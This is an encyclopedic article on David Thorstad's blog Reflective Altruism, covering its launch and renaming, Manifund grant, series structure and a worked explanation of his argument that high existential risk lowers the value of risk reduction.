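# Reflective Altruism: the founding, aims and format of David Thorstad's blog

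## The launch in December 2022 and what the blog set out to do

Reflective Altruism is a blog in which the philosopher David Thorstad draws on academic research to criticise effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then act on it. He announced the blog in December 2022 as Ineffective Altruism, but had dropped that title by May 2023. At the time of the announcement, Thorstad worked at an Oxford research institute close to the movement. He agrees with a good deal of the moral theory that its members rely on, but he doubts longtermism and the high estimates of existential risk that often accompany it.

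Effective altruism is both a research project and a global movement, according to *Find the best ways to help others*, a page on the movement's website. Its members compare whole causes as well as charities, looking for problems that are important, neglected and possible to make real progress on. They reach different conclusions, so some pay for bed nets against malaria, some work on animal welfare, and some try to prevent human extinction. Much of their debate takes place on the EA Forum, a public website where readers comment on posts and vote them up or down.

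In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2024) defined longtermism as the view that in a large class of decisions, the best option is the one that is best for the long-term future. In an October 2025 interview with Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast Into AI Safety, he distinguished a mild version from a strong one. The mild version, which he took from the philosopher William MacAskill, holds that the long-term future should be an important moral priority. The strong version holds that it is by far the most important thing to work on now. Thorstad mostly argues against the strong version, and he concedes that longtermism becomes more plausible as its defenders weaken it.

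*David Thorstad*, a Bio(un)ethical podcast episode with Thorstad, describes an existential risk as a threat that could "permanently destroy or drastically curtail humanity's future". Longtermists have an obvious reason to give such risks high priority, because if humanity dies out this century, no later generations will live.

A good deal of the academic work on these questions came out of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which did research in philosophy, economics and psychology at Oxford from 2018 until it closed in July 2025. According to the institute's *History of GPI*, its mission was to address unresolved questions that matter to people trying to do the most good, and to interest other academics in them. MacAskill and Thorstad were both on its staff.

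In *New blog*, Thorstad (2022) wrote that he had earned a degree in philosophy and mathematics from Haverford College, completed a Harvard doctorate under the philosopher Ned Hall, and briefly taught high-school mathematics in Massachusetts. The Portobello Bookshop's author note, *David Thorstad*, dates the doctorate to 2020. That same year he moved to Oxford to work with Hilary Greaves, a former director of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI). By the time the blog launched, he was a research fellow at GPI and a junior research fellow at Kellogg College. He was neither a supporter nor a critic of longtermism when he arrived. He told Into AI Safety that longtermism was part of the job, and that he stayed with it because he thought such an influential idea was worth getting right. He also works on bounded rationality, the study of what rationality requires of agents with limited powers.

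Thorstad had publicly expressed doubts about effective altruism before he started the blog. In a GPI working paper from March 2022, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), he criticized a common argument for reducing existential risk, and he posted a version on the EA Forum that August. In his Forum profile, he mentioned "some degree of skepticism about effective altruism" and offered to talk about it.

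### The announcement

Thorstad announced the blog on the EA Forum on 20 December 2022. The effective altruism movement was in the middle of a scandal because FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried had been one of its largest donors, had collapsed the month before. Thorstad introduced four series of posts, on academic papers, reviews of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, exaggerated risks and billionaire philanthropy. Ten posts were already online, half of them drawn from his working paper.

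The date of the first post is less certain. In *Blog update*, published on 14 May 2023, Thorstad (2023) called the blog five months old, which suggests a mid-December start. But he also recalled an early plan to write two or three posts a week, and at that rate he would have had to start in November to write ten posts. Either he began a few weeks before he told the Forum, or he published several posts at once.

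Thorstad said the blog would consist of long discussions in series, driven by academic research and written by someone who shared important views and methods with many effective altruists. He therefore recommended it to people who had twenty or thirty minutes to spend on a post, did not mind overlapping instalments, and thought that philosophy, if grounded in evidence, was a good way to learn about the world. He warned off readers who were short of time or not keen on philosophy, and anyone who wanted to know why a person with little in common with effective altruists might worry about the movement.

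Thorstad also wanted readers from outside the movement, one reason he gave for not simply writing on the Forum. In May 2023, replying to a question under the announcement, he named academic philosophers as a key audience and admitted that he often gave them less than he would like. He also got fewer outside readers than he hoped. A few days after that reply, in *Blog update*, he wrote that most of his readers were effective altruists, many of them deeply involved.

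Thorstad added a disclaimer because his employer was a centre of research on longtermism. He wrote that he was blogging in a personal capacity, that his views were not those of GPI or Oxford, and that many of them differed strongly from those of some of his colleagues.

Thorstad also addressed whether the blog, as its title might suggest, was a way of making fun of effective altruism. "Absolutely not," he wrote. He also denied wanting to show that the movement was worthless, persuade people to leave it or help destroy it. As evidence, he cited his several years at GPI, the almost a dozen workshops he had organised, his talks at the movement's conferences, his consulting for its major funder Open Philanthropy and the prizes he had won for his Forum posts. He would count himself successful if some of his posts helped others do good better.

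When a reader suggested in May 2023 that Thorstad copy everything he wrote to the Forum, he replied, under *Blog update*, "I'm not an effective altruist", and explained that he needed some distance from the movement. This was consistent with the announcement, where he had claimed to share views with effective altruists but not to be one.

Readers were divided on whether to take the denial at face value. Under the December 2024 update, a commenter called mhendric praised the blog as good-faith criticism and said other critics often seemed to argue in bad faith or to be badly misinformed. Another commenter in the same thread called Thorstad's treatment of the blogger Scott Alexander unfair and unethical.

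### Arguing from shared premises

Thorstad gave his fullest statement of what he shares with effective altruism in May 2023. In *Blog update*, he wrote that he accepts, or is sympathetic to, consequentialism, totalism, fanaticism and expected value maximisation, as well as the use of science, reasons and evidence to address global problems. Many critics of effective altruism would reject almost all of these.

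Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its outcomes are. Totalism ranks outcomes by the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, so an extra happy life makes the world better, other things being equal. Maximising expected value means multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adding the results, and choosing the act with the highest sum. Fanaticism, used here as a technical term, is the view that for any chance, however small, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better than a certain modest good.

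Together, these views seem to lead directly to longtermism. Suppose that one grant would certainly save 1,000 lives, while another would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. Suppose also that 10^16 people will live in the future if humanity survives. The second grant then has an expected value of 10^16 × 10^-9 = 10^7 lives, which is ten thousand times that of the first. Totalism implies that the future people count in this sum, and fanaticism implies that the result can't be dismissed just because the probability is so small.

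One way to resist the argument is to reject a premise. A critic might hold that creating happy people is morally neutral, which removes the 10^16 figure and leaves the roughly eight billion people alive now, for an expected gain of eight lives. Another critic might refuse to let one-in-a-billion chances govern decisions. Philosophers defend both positions, but neither does much to persuade a convinced totalist who maximises expected value, because such a reader has already considered the premise and kept it. Vasco Grilo, a regular commenter, made this point under *Blog update*. Grilo gives great weight to a form of total utilitarianism and was not persuaded by either objection, but found Thorstad's series on existential risk valuable.

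Thorstad disputes the numbers, not the moral theory, so a longtermist cannot answer him by defending totalism. In the working paper he argues that, across a range of assumptions, high existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it, roughly because a species that faces great danger in every century is unlikely to survive long enough to have a vast future. Suppose an argument of this kind lowers the expected number of future people from 10^16 to 10^11. The second grant would then save 100 lives in expectation, fewer than the 1,000 that the first would save for certain.

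The drawback of this approach, though, is that anyone who grants fanaticism and expected value has to take small probabilities of huge futures seriously, including the probability that the sceptic is wrong. If a reader accepts Thorstad's lower figure but keeps a 1 per cent credence in the original 10^16, that 1 per cent alone contributes 100,000 expected lives, and the longtermist grant again has the higher expected value. Thorstad therefore needs to do more than offer a more plausible best guess. He has to show that the optimistic scenarios are far less probable than that, or find several independent reasons for shrinking the total.

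Thorstad seems to have chosen to argue against longtermism with many overlapping objections, each of which asks the reader to accept fairly little. He told Into AI Safety that critics often look for a single fatal flaw, but that longtermism starts out looking rather good, so such an objection has to rest on a very strong claim. In the 2024 update, he recalled that when he arrived in Oxford, people widely thought that consequentialism, totalism and fanaticism led almost inevitably to longtermism. He said the main aim of his research on longtermism has been to show that someone who likes that combination of views may still not be convinced.

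Thorstad's doubts about risk estimates are similar. He wrote in reply to Grilo that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction this century should frighten people badly, but he thinks the evidence does not support figures that high.

### Noah Scales and the two climate estimates

Less than three hours after the announcement, a Forum user named Noah Scales posted the first long objection. Scales had read the opening posts on climate change and thought they did not match the blog's name. As Scales saw it, Thorstad had contrasted the estimate of climate risk in *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, with a report by John Halstead, another effective altruist. Scales thought the useful comparison was with climate researchers outside the movement, who in Scales's view took the danger far more seriously than Ord or Halstead did. Scales wanted Thorstad to say where both were wrong and to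 challenge the movement's core beliefs about evidence and probability, or else to change the title, because a blog that defended prevailing views should not be called Ineffective Altruism. The comment ended up with more votes than any other under the announcement.

Thorstad replied within minutes that climate was only a first case study. He meant to apply its lessons to risks on which his opinions would be less welcome, such as artificial intelligence. He had reviewed a well-known report on that subject by Joseph Carlsmith and estimated a far lower probability of disaster than Carlsmith did. He later recalled a comment on the website LessWrong that mocked his figure of 0.00002 per cent, or one in five million. On probability he mostly sided with the movement, and he was fairly sympathetic to the Bayesian view that people should hold beliefs in degrees and revise them as evidence comes in.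 He promised sharper criticism and acknowledged that he should perhaps "punch things up a bit".

Scales was right about the title, and Thorstad in effect agreed by changing it. The complaint about substance is harder to settle, because Scales thought effective altruists underrated climate change, while Thorstad thought Ord had overrated it as a cause of extinction. For Thorstad's purpose, a report from inside the movement is a sensible source, since Ord's admirers cannot easily dismiss it as hostile. But it is only as good as Halstead's research, and a reader who knew neither author had little basis for judging it. Another commenter, Ramiro, worried that people would take "Ord vs. Halstead" as the final word, and noted that Ord had adjusted a general prior for human extinction, while Halstead had written a long report. Thorstad replied that he had started with climate because the evidence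 was easier to get at than for most risks, and because a much-cited estimate looked far too high.

Thorstad was also willing to defend some of the movement's framework in the exchange. Scales saw little practical point in separating catastrophic risks from existential ones, since both are terrible and call for much the same response. Thorstad replied with the longtermist argument that a catastrophe could ruin billions of lives, but there are so many possible future people that losing them would be many orders of magnitude worse. He concluded that it matters a great deal which kind of risk one is facing.

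A third reader, Nick Laing, asked whether Thorstad was really criticising longtermism rather than effective altruism. Thorstad largely agreed. Much of his scepticism was about longtermism, and he thought the movement's work on nearer-term problems had often done a lot of good. He said he also wanted to write about practices common to both halves of the movement. He had already suggested some topics to Scales, including the weight given to unpublished reports and blog posts, the influence of money on research and the status of women in the community.

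## How the name, funding and schedule changed after 2023

Thorstad had renamed the blog from Ineffective Altruism to Reflective Altruism by 14 May 2023, when he posted *Blog update* on the EA Forum. He admitted there that he had hardly tried out the original title on anyone before using it. It "hit much harder" than he intended and misled readers about what the blog contained and how serious it was. It also overlapped with earlier online discourse that he hadn't known about and wanted no part in, though he did not identify it. After feedback from readers, he chose the new name to signal that he uses academic research to reflect on questions the effective altruism movement raises.

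A comment under the update supports his worry about the old title. Devin Kalish wrote that nearly everyone Kalish had shown the blog to could quickly tell that it was better than the title suggested. Those readers had opened it on a friend's recommendation, though, and someone who saw only the title had less reason to look further.

The web address took much longer to change. In July 2023 a Forum user, matthew.vandermerwe, congratulated Thorstad on the new name but noted that the address still contained the old one, although two suitable replacements were available. Thorstad replied that he was not good at technology and asked how he could move the blog without breaking the links between his posts. These links mattered because he wrote the blog in series, and later posts often referred to earlier ones. He announced in December 2024 that the move was complete, about a year and a half after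 he had announced the name.

### From weekly posts to one every two weeks

Thorstad at first planned to publish two or three short posts a week, but he found that most readers preferred less frequent posts that covered more of an argument at once. By May 2023 he had switched to one post a week, often of 3,000 to 5,000 words, or 20 to 25 minutes of audio. He wrote these in addition to his academic papers, which he regards as his main work. He warned readers that he might have to halve the pace in the autumn, when he was due to leave GPI for an assistant professorship at Vanderbilt University, because he had heard that the first year on the tenure track was "quite brutal".

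In 2024, Thorstad went from one post a week to one every two weeks. In December he told readers that after starting his new job at Vanderbilt, he was no longer confident that he could write something good every week. He expected to keep the new schedule. According to his 2024 CV, in his first year there he taught an introduction to philosophy, a graduate seminar on inquiry and two courses on artificial intelligence, and served as the philosophy department's secretary.

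The blog was still active a year later. Copies of two posts, one from his series on the movement's habits of reasoning and one on forecasts of AI progress, appeared on the EA Forum on 26 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Those dates are weak evidence of how fast he now writes, since a copy can go up well after the original, so the two-week schedule is best treated as his stated plan.

After leaving the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), Thorstad kept a link with it as a senior research associate. GPI closed almost two years after his move, so he did not lose his job and the blog did not lose its home. GPI said on its website that it hoped interested researchers would continue much of its work, and it left its research agendas and a list of publications online. That list includes *Essays on Longtermism*, which Thorstad edited with Hilary Greaves and Jacob Barrett. He had expected the book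 in 2024, but Oxford University Press published it in 2025.

### What the first five months taught him about readers

Several readers told Thorstad that they found long posts easier to listen to than to read. Around March 2023 he began making audio versions with text-to-speech software, and by May he planned to provide one for every new post, except perhaps a few technical ones that the software handled badly. He was also adding audio to older posts, working backwards, which took some time and money.

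Thorstad had assumed that people would find the blog if he wrote it. "It turns out that you have to tell people about your blog", he wrote, listing updates on the Forum, word of mouth and Twitter as ways to do this. He also used Twitter to comment on events as they happened. He refused to link to his Facebook page, which he called "embarrassingly dead". In a later progress report to a funder, he wrote that the blog grew mainly through word of mouth and mentions elsewhere, which he liked because it brought in interested readers and helped him keep the quality high.

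Thorstad was most surprised that difficulty did not seem to put readers off. He had started some lighter series partly to fill the gaps between harder posts, but the lighter posts began to get fewer hits. He decided to worry less about how demanding his posts were. He gave no figures, and the lighter posts also differed from the harder ones in subject, so difficulty may not explain the gap. Most of his readers were committed effective altruists, many of them used to long arguments about risk and probability, so what he learned from them may not hold for the wider audience he hoped to attract.

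### The Manifund grant

The blog was costing Thorstad more than he had expected. In 2023, after he renamed it but before he left Oxford, he applied for funding through Manifund, a website where people publicly describe their projects and donors choose which to support. He listed yearly costs of about $250 for web hosting, $100 for Twitter and $200 for text-to-speech. A graphic designer had made the logo for free because Thorstad couldn't afford to pay for one. He estimated that two years would cost between $1,000 and $2,000 and asked for the lower amount. He promised to spend all of it on expenses and take no salary.

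Within 12 hours he had an offer of $2,000. The items on his list add up to $550 a year, so the grant could have kept the blog going at its existing size for more than three and a half years.

The offer came from Austin Chen, one of Manifund's founders. When his colleague Rachel Weinberg publicly asked him what excited him about the project and why he had gone over the target, Chen replied that he had many disagreements with Thorstad's work but thought it good that someone was there to "keep EA/longtermist causes honest". He agreed with much of what Thorstad had written about peer review in the movement's publications, but disagreed with his criticism of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that an effective altruist charity had bought as a venue for events. He liked how Thorstad responded to comments and was especially keen to hear his views on Manifund's own regranting programme, which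 gives individuals budgets to award as they see fit.

Chen also had second thoughts about the amount. He wrote that he had perhaps been too hasty because he was comparing the request with the much larger grants he had been looking at. He would have cut the amount to $1,000 if there had been a convenient way, but it was probably not worth the trouble for such a small sum.

Thorstad had warned potential donors in the application that anyone who liked the views he criticised might think he was doing "exactly the wrong thing". He added that he "might be among the worst people ever born" to someone who believed existential risk was very high.

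### Does the money compromise the criticism?

Thorstad had himself explained why a reader might worry about such a grant. In *Epistemics (Part 1)*, published on 29 April 2023, he argued that the movement's money distorts research. It gives some authors and topics more prestige than they would otherwise have. It draws scholars to subjects such as existential risk because jobs are available there, including well-funded posts with no teaching. He argued that it also shifts published opinion towards what funders already believe. Funders can cause this shift without anyone being dishonest, simply by finding and rewarding work that resonates with them.

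Some of this fits Thorstad's own career. He began working on longtermism because it came with a research post at GPI, and he told Jacob Haimes in an October 2025 interview, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, that effective altruists' money had primarily paid for that post. Open Philanthropy, one of the institute's backers, recommended two further grants to it after February 2023, totalling £2,395,000, for operating costs. Without such money, Thorstad might never have written about longtermism.

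The blog grant is also small compared with other money Thorstad has received from the effective altruism movement. On his CV, he lists $40,000 from the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2022 and £20,000 in 2023, both for events and shared with a co-organiser. He also lists $24,460 from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund for a summer diversity programme. In his Manifund application, he pointed donors to this list, declared support from the Templeton Foundation for unrelated work, and said he was taking no other funding for the blog.

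His more recent support comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money, he told Haimes, comes from Silicon Valley. The fund paid for his work on *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, a paper that disputes mathematical arguments that many kinds of AI system would seek power. He disclosed the grant in December 2024 and again in *Getting it right (Part 4)*, a post praising how effective altruists treat their critics. In that post he also mentioned that Manifund had given him twice what he asked for.

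The Manifund grant does not seem to have softened what Thorstad wrote about the movement's donors, or kept him from subjects that might displease Chen. In *Billionaire philanthropy (Part 7)*, which Matrice Jacobine shared on the Forum in November 2024, he argued that what a few rich people consider worth funding largely determines what gets funded. He named Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz as the donors who now had that influence, and suggested that philanthropists have important conservative biases. Earlier that year, in a series on race science, he had devoted a post to Manifest, a conference run by Manifold, the prediction-market company that Chen had co-founded. He mentioned the new series in a progress report on Manifund's site.

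Thorstad had a draft on donor discretion by May 2023 but published nothing under that heading until November 2024, so he added little to his series on billionaires for the first year or more after the grant. Overwork seems a better explanation for the delay than reluctance to offend donors. He had a new job in that period, was writing half as many posts, and left other series idle too, including one on reviews of *What We Owe the Future*. When the post did appear, it criticised the movement's biggest donors by name.

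None of this can rule out that funding influenced which posts he didn't write. Readers can compare what he published before and after a grant, but they cannot see the subjects he dropped, and he may not know why some ideas appealed to him more than others. The blog grant gives him little reason to hold back, since he could cover $550 a year from his salary as a professor. Research grants are a more plausible source of pressure, because they are larger and he may want another.

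Money can also affect which critics people hear, even if it doesn't change what those critics write. Chen paid for a critic who shares many of the movement's assumptions and responds well to feedback. The commenter mhendric showed a similar preference under *Blog update*, praising Thorstad's rigour and good intentions. mhendric had also read half of *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, a collection of essays against effective altruism, and dismissed that half as outlandish and full of buzzwords. If donors choose critics in the same way, they will get objections they can use but will seldom fund critics who reject their whole approach. Another commenter, Jason, suggested that funders sympathetic to the movement pay to have existing critical papers rewritten in plainer language, which he thought would avoid some of the problems of commissioning new criticism. The Manifund grant came close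 to this, since much of the blog explains papers that Thorstad had already written.

Thorstad also has reasons to be harsher than effective altruists would like, because an academic who wants to publish and win tenure has to satisfy editors and referees as well as any donor. In a comment collected on his Forum profile, he wrote that journals most often reject his papers on the movement because editors or referees think the views he criticises are too weak to deserve a reply. One referee complained that a claim in his paper *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* was not strong enough, and he strengthened it.

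When Thorstad spoke to Haimes, Vanderbilt was considering a compact with the Trump administration that offered universities preferential treatment in return for accepting its conditions. Thorstad declined to give his opinion of the compact and said this was because he did not yet have tenure.

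## How a series works, with one followed from paper to posts

Thorstad divides the blog into series and numbers the posts in each. A long series may contain sub-series on narrower subjects, and a new post may begin with a summary of the earlier ones. Part 4 of *Getting it right*, for instance, opens with a short paragraph on each of the first three parts.

In *Blog update*, he also gave each series a status, such as completed, ongoing or temporarily paused. He had paused his series on reviews of *What We Owe the Future* until scholarly journals published their reviews. By December 2024 he expected it to stay paused, because the book was no longer new and many of the recent reviews hadn't impressed him much.

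### From four series to at least fourteen

The blog had four series in December 2022 and six by May 2023, after Thorstad added "Belonging" and "Epistemics". In December 2024 he listed thirteen. Part of the increase came from counting two former sub-series on academic papers as separate series, but he had also started six new ones, five of them in the previous twelve months. He later added "Getting it right", bringing the total to at least fourteen.

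Most series on the blog are about Thorstad's own papers, other scholars' work, risk estimates or the movement's conduct. The part counts below are from December 2024 unless the table gives another date.

| Series | Kind | Parts and status |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils | Own paper | 9, complete |
| Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk | Own paper | 5, complete |
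| Against the singularity hypothesis | Own paper | 6, complete |
| The scope of longtermism | Own paper | 3, continuing |
| Papers I learned from | Other scholars | 3, continuing |
| Academics review *What We Owe the Future* | Other scholars | 3, paused |
| The good it promises | Other scholars | 7, paused |
| Exaggerating the risks | Risk estimates | At least 20 by January 2026 |
| Epistemics | Conduct | At least 10 by December 2025 |
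| Billionaire philanthropy | Conduct | 7, continuing |
| Belonging | Conduct | 4, paused |
| Human biodiversity | Conduct | 4, continuing |
| Harms | Side effects of reducing risk | 4, continuing |
| Getting it right | What the movement does well | At least 4, begun after 2024 |

In the series on other scholars, Thorstad sometimes lets them present their own work. Part 2 of "Papers I learned from" covers Richard Pettigrew's work on what risk-averse ways of making decisions imply for longtermism. In Part 3, Nikhil Venkatesh and Kacper Kowalczyk present their reply to Pettigrew.

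"Exaggerating the risks" is the longest series, in which Thorstad examines the evidence for prominent estimates of existential risk. He began with climate change, covering crop failure, heat stress, sea level rise, tipping points and runaway greenhouse effects. He then wrote three posts on Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and nine on biological risk, where he answered Toby Ord and William MacAskill and discussed whether language models make biological attacks more likely. Part 20 is about *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, and discusses one of its two methods for forecasting when AI would outperform human programmers.

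The series on conduct are about how people in effective altruism and the communities around it behave. "Belonging" covers a racist email by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a *TIME* investigation into sexual harassment and abuse in the movement. Thorstad was glad that he had no reason to add to the series in 2024. "Human biodiversity", named after a current label for race science, covers how such ideas have influenced effective altruism and the communities around it. "Harms" fits none of the four kinds well. It considers the harms that efforts to reduce existential risk might cause, including distraction from other problems, more surveillance, slower technological development and greater inequality.

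"Getting it right" is the one series devoted to praise. Its first three parts are about effective altruists' generosity, their work on global health and their ambition. In Part 4, on criticism, Thorstad draws on a theory from cognitive science that people reason largely to defend what they and their communities already believe. On this theory, individuals are poor at spotting their own mistakes, but a group can do well if its members disagree and say so. Thorstad therefore praises the movement for paying people to disagree with it, as in a $120,000 contest for criticism on the EA Forum in 2022 and a $225,000 contest on AI that Open Philanthropy ran in 2023.

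### Why high risk can make risk reduction less valuable

"Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils" was Thorstad's first series on one of his own papers, which he later published in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* under a new title, *High risk, low reward*. Parts 1 to 3 set out a tension and the best way to resolve it, and Parts 4 to 6 discuss three arguments for that resolution. Thorstad then applies the model to biosecurity in Part 7, draws wider implications in Part 8 and answers objections in Part 9.

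The tension is between two claims that longtermists often make together. The first, existential risk pessimism, is that existential risk this century is very high. Thorstad sets it at 20 per cent, close to Ord's estimate of one in six. The second, which he calls the astronomical value thesis, is that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomical value. Most people would expect the first claim to support the second, since a likely disaster usually deserves more attention than an unlikely one.

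Thorstad tests this with a simple model that he credits to Ord, though he disputes Ord's estimate of the danger. The model assumes that each century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that the risk of extinction in every century is the same, r. The chance of surviving i centuries is then (1 − r)^i. Multiplying each century's value by the chance of reaching its end, and adding up the results over all future centuries, gives the future an expected value of v(1 − r)/r. This is 4v if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 999v if it is 0.1 per cent.

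If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f without affecting later centuries, the chance of survival rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v/r, the value of this century plus that of the future after it. The cut is therefore worth f × r × v/r = f × v, which does not depend on r.

If r is 20 per cent, a one-tenth cut lowers the risk to 18 per cent. That adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth 5v, so the cut is worth 0.1v. If r is 2 per cent, a one-tenth cut adds only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50v, so the cut is again worth 0.1v. The results match because a higher r increases the number of points removed and reduces the value of survival in the same proportion.

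Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth only v, the value of one century. That is a great deal but not astronomical, so small reductions can be worth little. Thorstad gives the example of an action that cuts the risk by one trillionth. If ten billion people live in a century, one trillionth of the century's value is about a hundredth of one life, and lifting a few people out of poverty may well do more good.

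### Changing the assumptions

Thorstad tries several changes that a pessimist might ask for. One is to measure cuts in risk in percentage points, since cutting risk from 20 to 10 per cent is probably harder than cutting it from 2 to 1. This makes things worse for the pessimist, because a one-point cut is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20 per cent and 0.5v when it is 2 per cent.

Another is to assume that a single cut lowers the risk in every future century. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth five-ninths of v, and one of nine-tenths is worth 45v. Thorstad knows of no proposal that could lower the risk permanently in this way.

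The value of a century might also grow over time. This would make reducing risk more valuable, and far more so if risk is low. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries passed, a one-tenth cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v at 20 per cent risk and 50v at 0.2 per cent. If it grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5v and 49,950v respectively.

This part of the argument is more fragile than the rest. Thorstad posted a version on the EA Forum in 2022, and a reader objected that a later century could be worth a billion times as much as this one, given how little of the sun's energy people use. Thorstad agreed that assuming constant value would be a mistake and said that his conclusions held under several kinds of steady growth. But he hadn't considered growth that rises sharply and then levels off, which the reader thought more realistic.

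That case makes a large difference. Suppose the value of a century jumps a billionfold after ten centuries and stays there, while the risk remains at 20 per cent for ever. Humanity has about an 11 per cent chance of lasting ten centuries, and a one-tenth cut in this century's risk is worth roughly ten million v. Thorstad therefore has to deny that such a jump is at all likely. In an appendix to the paper, he gives some reasons to doubt it. Demographers expect the world's population to shrink, and a species would have to be very intent on expansion to settle space in every direction. He also points out that growth has to start soon to help much.

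### The time of perils hypothesis

The escape Thorstad takes most seriously is the time of perils hypothesis, which he traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that new technology has made the present unusually dangerous, but that if humanity learns to manage this technology, existential risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth still raises the chance of surviving it by two percentage points. But survival is now worth 1,000v instead of 5v, so the cut is worth 20v, two hundred times as much as before, and almost all of that value comes from the later, low-risk centuries.

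The value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth depends greatly on how long the perilous period lasts and how far the risk falls afterwards. The table below gives that value, assuming a risk of 20 per cent throughout the period.

| Later risk per century | 1 perilous century | 2 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

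(In a late draft of the paper, Thorstad gives 160 centuries for two perilous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1 per cent. His own formula gives 16.)

If the danger lasts for fifty centuries, later safety hardly matters, because humanity will almost certainly die out first. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should try hard to survive the weekend. The second is very unlikely to live through the year whatever happens, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

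So a pessimist who can't count on explosive growth can claim astronomical value for risk reduction only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is tiny. High risk today is not evidence of either. If powerful technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology might make the future even more dangerous.

### Three defences and Thorstad's replies

Part 4 is about space settlement, which some writers expect to bring safety because a catastrophe on one planet would spare people on the others. Thorstad accepts this for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, against a total risk of one in six. In the pessimists' own view, most of the danger comes from engineered diseases and from AI systems with the wrong goals. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a few colonists on Mars would stop a machine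 able to take over the Earth. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but people won't build those for many millennia, and by then the perilous period would no longer be short. Matthew Rendall disputed this part of the case in an April 2024 reply, *Space settlement and the time of perils*.

In Part 5, Thorstad turns to an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which he counts among the best for the hypothesis. Economists have suggested that countries damage their environment as they grow rich, then start to repair it once they are rich enough. Aschenbrenner applies this idea to existential risk. In his model, one part of the economy produces consumer goods and another produces safety. Risk rises with the output of goods and falls with the output of safety. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose from a catastrophe, so they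 ought to move workers and research into safety. Aschenbrenner proves that under certain conditions an ideal allocation of resources drives the risk towards zero.

Thorstad objects that pessimists mostly fear technology, while consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's model. Replacing consumption with technology would be a substantial change. Both parts of the economy use technology, so there is no reason to assume the proofs would still work. Safety research can also be dangerous. Deflecting an asteroid would require new technology, but Ord opposes developing it because someone could use it to send an asteroid towards the Earth. Societies also may not allocate resources ideally. Every country gains from global safety, so each has a reason to leave the expense to others, and elections reward politicians for quick results.

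The last defence, in Part 6, is that humanity will grow wiser. Sagan thought people had become powerful without becoming wise enough to handle their power. Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, even if individuals don't change much. Thorstad mainly objects that neither explains why this should happen soon or how it would cut the risk so steeply.

He does try to put a limit on what unity could achieve. He considers a country with 5 per cent of the world's population, a share that only China and India exceed. If that country began to care about everyone, it would care about twenty times as many people as before, so reducing existential risk could become at most twenty times as important to it. By comparison, the fall in risk from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent is two hundredfold. The comparison is rough, because nobody knows how much the risk would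 fall if governments cared twenty times as much about it.

These replies weaken three arguments for the time of perils hypothesis without showing that it is false. Thorstad calls the arguments inconclusive, and in the paper he puts no probability on the hypothesis. The reply *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* takes advantage of this omission.

### What the posts add to the paper

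The clearest addition is Part 7, in which Thorstad applies the model to cost-effectiveness calculations for biosecurity work. He thinks people who make such calculations often ignore background risk, the chance that something else will destroy humanity later even if the work succeeds. He thought the point worth developing, and in May 2023 he announced a follow-up paper that would discuss it along with two other mistakes. The paper became *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, and he then wrote a five-part series about it. Thorstad therefore used the blog to work out new research as well as to explain finished work.

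Part 9, which replies to general objections, is also an addition, because the paper has no separate section for them. Thorstad devotes none of the nine parts to the paper's proofs or its appendix on faster growth, so readers who want to check the algebra need the paper. Readers who want less algebra can try *High Risk, Low Reward*, his guest post for Oxford's Practical Ethics blog.

The philosophical implications appear in both the paper and the posts. One is that high risk gives longtermism's critics a reason to discount the future without claiming that later people matter less. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, the chance that anyone will be alive in a thousand years to enjoy a benefit is only about one in nine. Another is that consequentialism may ask for fewer sacrifices for distant generations. Thorstad still allows that some projects to reduce existential risk may be worth funding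 for the sake of people alive today, and he has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing its own destruction.

The paper and the three posts on defences of the hypothesis do not address what may be its most important defence, that advanced AI will end the time of perils. A single powerful system, or whoever controls it, might manage every other danger. Thorstad sets this aside in a footnote, saying it raises too many questions about AI to answer in one paper.

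### Against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad took up one of those questions in "Against the singularity hypothesis", a series he published in 2024. The hypothesis is roughly that self-improving AI systems will improve faster and faster until they are many times more intelligent than an ordinary person. After introducing it, Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt it in Parts 2 and 3, answers the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom in Parts 4 and 5, and draws lessons in Part 6. He mainly argues that the hypothesis depends on assumptions about growth that its defenders haven't adequately supported. One of his reasons is that good ideas tend to get harder to find, so each improvement may take more work than the last.

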